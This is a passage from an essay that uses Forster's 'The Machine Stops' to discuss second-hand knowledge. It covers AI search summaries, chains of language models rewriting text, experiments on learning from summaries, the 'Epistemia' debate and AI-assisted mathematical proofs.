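The decay of the Machine is a difficulty for Kuno's case, because everyone perceives it at first hand and doing so doesn't help them. Vashti gets used to the sigh in the Brisbane symphony, just as others get used to stinking bath water and defective rhymes from the poetry machine. People complain bitterly about each fault and then forget it. They become really angry only when the beds fail to appear, because nobody can get used to going without sleep.

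Slow decline is hard to perceive, because each day is much like the one before. To remember that the sigh was new, Vashti would have needed second-hand knowledge, either from an old recording or from a friend who could tell her how the symphony used to sound.

Vashti also needs to know what other people are hearing. One friend is troubled by a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it is in the wall or in the friend's own head. A second person in the room could have settled the question. When Vashti asks the Committee of the Mending Apparatus whether others have complained, it refuses to answer. People all over the world are independently witnessing the same breakdown, but nobody puts their reports together.

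Kuno realises that the Machine is stopping. He says that he knows the signs, but not what they are, and Vashti is sure he cannot mean the music because he detests it. His time outside may have helped him recognise them. He had heard the Machine's hum since birth, but he became aware of it only when he climbed out of its range in the shaft. He tells his mother, "The Machine hums! Did you know that?", but she first notices the hum when it stops.

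## Readers who apply the speech to feeds and AI

Readers applied Forster's story to the internet before they applied it to AI. In a 2015 Los Angeles Times column, *A great author foresaw our discontent with the ‘Internet of Things’*, Michael Hiltzik read it as a critique of "life lived secondhand" and compared Vashti's lectures with the online university courses then in fashion. He called the ideas in them "premasticated hand-me-downs" and quoted the first words of the lecturer's speech as an example. His main worry, though, was that technology drives people apart while seeming to bring them together. Kuno's complaint about seeing only "something like you" on a screen fits that worry better than the speech does.

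In a 2017 post, Holbo wrote that Forster "kind of predicted the internet". Andrew Brown's comment under the post, which likens the speech to Wikipedia's rule against original research, is more precise because it refers to an actual policy on sources. But Brown also mentions the "citation needed" tag, which doesn't fit the speech, because Wikipedia asks editors to cite sources so that readers can check them, while the lecturer tells his audience not to go back to sources.

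### Summaries, chatbots and feeds

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, applies the speech to AI search in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster’s “The Machine Stops”*. He argues that AI is turning the internet from a place of "first-hand discovery" into "pre-masticated mush". Google now answers many searches with a summary, so people who would once have visited his site read the summary instead. He adds this starves the writers whose work the summaries use. He quotes the columnist Drew Magary, who says publishers lost a quarter or more of their traffic almost overnight when Google gave less prominence to outside links.

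Visitors to Solove's site learn directly what Solove thinks, and readers of a summary do not, though reading a website is first-hand only in a loose sense. Solove's point about starving writers is closer to Forster's story. If the people who investigate things can no longer make a living, future summaries will have only old work to draw on, as lectures on the sea do in the story after respirators are abolished.

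Solove's summary of the story contains the kind of mistake that worries him. He says that Vashti and Kuno had never met in person before her journey, but anyone who checks the story will find that Forster mentions her visit to him in the public nursery and his later visits to her.

Some evidence also suggests that language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not simply replace web browsing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday browsing and found that people who used language models tended to explore more of the web. They also divided their attention among sites differently, so Solove could lose visitors even while his former readers explored more widely. The finding is a correlation, and curious people may simply use language models more and browse more widely.

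The essay in UnHerd compares the story's culture to "algorithmic chatbots" and to Hollywood producers who keep remaking an old blockbuster, because all of them reuse past work instead of renewing themselves through contact with the world. It describes the lecturer's tenth-hand history as a "flat and narrow presentism" from which people learn only what their own age already assumes. The essay uses no mathematics, but this conclusion is close to what Griffiths and Kalish proved about chains of learners.

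The philosopher Maria Brincker defends mediated knowledge more than Solove does. In *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation* (2026), she discusses addictive design and personalisation based on users' data. She traces many of the harms to the loss of temporal, navigational and social conditions that people need to fit mediated experiences into an understanding of the world. She does not blame mediation or automation in itself.

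The story illustrates each loss: Vashti's lack of a record of how the symphony used to sound, Kuno's lost sense of near and far, and the Committee's refusal to say whether others have complained. A feed can cause similar losses by putting an old video next to a new one, leaving out where each comes from, and showing every user a different selection. On Brincker's account, a feed with dates, places and a common front page would do less harm, though it would be just as mediated.

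### Eight names and an ellipsis

Solove's quotation of the speech replaces the lecturer's list of authorities with an ellipsis. The list matters to the comparison because the lecturer uses it to tell his audience whose thoughts they are getting, and he even warns them that Ho-Yung is sceptical and Gutch impetuous. A listener who ignored his advice could look for Carlyle's book. An AI summary may merge a dozen pages without showing which claim came from which, and some of those pages may have been written by a model.

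Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call this the "laundering of provenance". People normally adjust their trust to what they know about a speaker's competence and motives, which they cannot do when they do not know who is speaking. The slant of a summary can matter too. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages with no AI summary, one that stressed the benefits of the topic, or one that stressed its harms. The summaries influenced what people thought about the topic.

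The lecturer also gives one lecture to everybody, so his listeners could discuss the same words. Two people with personalised feeds may not realise that they have seen different things. Chatbots resemble both the lecture and the feed, since a single model answers millions of people in private conversations. If three friends ask it the same question and get the same answer, they may treat the answers as independent confirmation, although all three came from the same model.

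Feeds are better than the lecture in one important respect, because they carry eyewitness footage. A person who films a flood from a bedroom window and posts the video does roughly what Kuno wanted to do, which was to tell others what he had seen. Viewers still depend on testimony about when and where the person filmed it, and whether it is genuine. But they can compare it with other people's videos of the same street, whereas nobody underground has any such footage after the authorities close the surface.

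### Models that rewrite one another's text

UnHerd's charge of presentism suggests passing a text through many language models to see whether it drifts towards the models' own habits. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They ran five chains for each combination, or 1,800 in all. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

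The researchers then measured how much a chain's final value depended on its initial value. For each property they fitted a straight line, final value = *I* + *s* × initial value. If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value. If *s* is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another brings the value closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − *s*. If *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.5, for example, the attractor is 600 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 800 after one chain, 700 after two and 650 after three, while a text of 200 would grow to 400, 500 and 550.

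Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Of the properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing. Attractors were stronger when the models could continue the text freely than when they had to rephrase it. The first rewriting didn't reliably predict the later ones, since a text's difficulty could stay much the same after one step and then change dramatically over the whole chain.

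These results fit UnHerd's charge in style, but Perez and colleagues did not measure whether the texts stayed true. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. A separate model then split each result into claims and checked them against the original. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

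The damage varied widely. On news articles, Meta's Llama model lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When the researchers removed almost all randomness from the model's word choice, accuracy through French dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped.

Mohamed and colleagues also unintentionally tested the lecturer's advice to use "many and varied" intermediaries. When translating through French, chains that mixed Llama with a model from the French company Mistral did worse than either model alone. Through Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral's model but worse than Llama. Adding a third model slightly slowed the loss in one translation experiment, but mixing all three produced the fastest decline when the task was to rephrase. With two models and four intermediate languages,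 only about 5% of the claims in a text still matched the original after ten rounds, though each round involved five translations. Varied intermediaries did not reliably correct one another, presumably because none had access to the original.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and those in the translation study were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Current models would probably lose less at each step. The chains were also longer than most people will encounter. A search summary usually draws on the web page itself, which makes it second-hand or third-hand, and a reader can still open the page.

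The chains will matter more as models read more pages that other models helped to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also point out that people select and correct much of this text before it circulates further, a step the experiments left out.

### Learning from a summary

Even an accurate summary may teach people less than the pages behind it. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both professors of marketing, tested this in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them in detail:

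- In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice.
- In the second, 1,979 people did the same task, but the researchers gave everyone the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT.
- In the third, everyone used Google to learn about healthy living, and read either ordinary results or Google's AI summary. Other participants then rated the advice without knowing how its authors had learned.

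People who learned from summaries spent less time on the task and felt they had learned less than people who used web links. Their advice was shorter, more generic, and varied less from person to person, and readers were less likely to say they would follow it.

Another experiment suggests that links to sources may not solve the problem. Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that participants whose chatbot supplied live links with its answers had little motivation to open them after reading the summary, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used web search. This resembles Vashti's failure to use a respirator while she still could.

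Both groups in these experiments learned about gardening from what other people had written, rather than by gardening. The web group did better because they had to compare and combine several sources themselves. The results therefore support reading the sources more than they support Kuno's case for going outside.

They also have limits as evidence about learning. Participants received the same pay however good their advice was, and most had no friend waiting for it. Their own sense of how much they had learned and the quality of one piece of writing measure knowledge only indirectly. Melumad herself recommends chatbots for quick factual questions. The evidence in education is so far more favourable to AI, according to *The calculator analogy*, which reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025. These generally associate using language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and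 knowledge, and smaller, more fragile gains in autonomy.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied decisions instead of learning. People who searched with a language model worked faster than people using ordinary search, and their decisions were about as accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they trusted it too much. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people notice the errors without affecting the other results, so a design change can restore some of the checking that a summary discourages.

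### The dispute over "Epistemia"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call this loss of checking "Epistemia". They mean a condition in which plausible language replaces judging whether something is true, so that people feel they know a thing without having checked it. A search engine used to offer documents and leave the judging to the user, whereas a chatbot combines its sources into one confident answer. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues think the condition persists even when the answer is correct, because the user has still not evaluated it.

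They trace the problem to the way models produce text. A model repeatedly generates the next word or piece of a word from learned probabilities, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to values, and argue that the model has only a superficial counterpart to each. In their view, making a model larger improves its fluency but gives it no access to the facts.

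Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think the comparison is unfair. It includes the human's body, colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes, but leaves out the model's search tools and the people who check its output. An isolated human is not very reliable either, since people often mistake correlation for cause and express too much confidence. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, even though it does not perceive as an observer does, because they can check what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo conclude that one should judge the whole practice, including who verifies the text and who answers for the consequences.

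Forster's story supports their side of the dispute. Vashti and the lecturers have human senses, memories and feelings, yet they still accept a lecture because it is stimulating. These faculties do not protect them once their society has given up checking. That is also a reason to take the warning seriously, because checking can fail even when everyone involved is human.

### Reasoning that a reader can check

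Mathematics provides the best case against likening AI to Forster's lecturer. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. "Linear time" means the work grows in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means the method makes no random choices. In the 1990s researchers found a linear-time method that uses random choices, but the deterministic problem stayed open for decades.

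The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They themselves verified, simplified and clarified the argument. They received the ideas at second hand, from a machine, but they still found out whether the ideas were right.

A much simpler argument about spanning trees shows why. If the towns are divided into two groups in any way, and no two links cost the same, the cheapest link between the groups must belong to the minimum spanning tree. If a tree left it out, adding it would create a loop, and the loop would have to cross between the groups again by a more expensive link. Removing that link would keep every town connected at a lower total cost, so the original tree was not the cheapest.

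Anyone who follows this argument has the evidence for its conclusion and does not need to know who thought of it, even if it passed through ten people or came from a chatbot. If one of them had garbled a step, the next careful reader could have noticed the gap and perhaps repaired it. The people in the lecturer's chain cannot catch mistakes this way.

Readers can also delegate the checking. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), another paper on spanning trees, discloses the use of two AI models to check and review its results. Some proofs may be too long or strange for people to follow. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that AI has verified the solution to a century-old problem and asks whether anyone will ever understand it. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, can show that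 such a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. People then depend on the checker much as Hardwig's physicists depend on one another, but others can repeat the check, preferably with a different program.

This defence of AI works only for claims that can be presented with their evidence. A reader can judge a proof from what it contains, but cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a report that a crowd broke the windows at Versailles is true. Somebody has to have seen the windows or found a record by someone who did.
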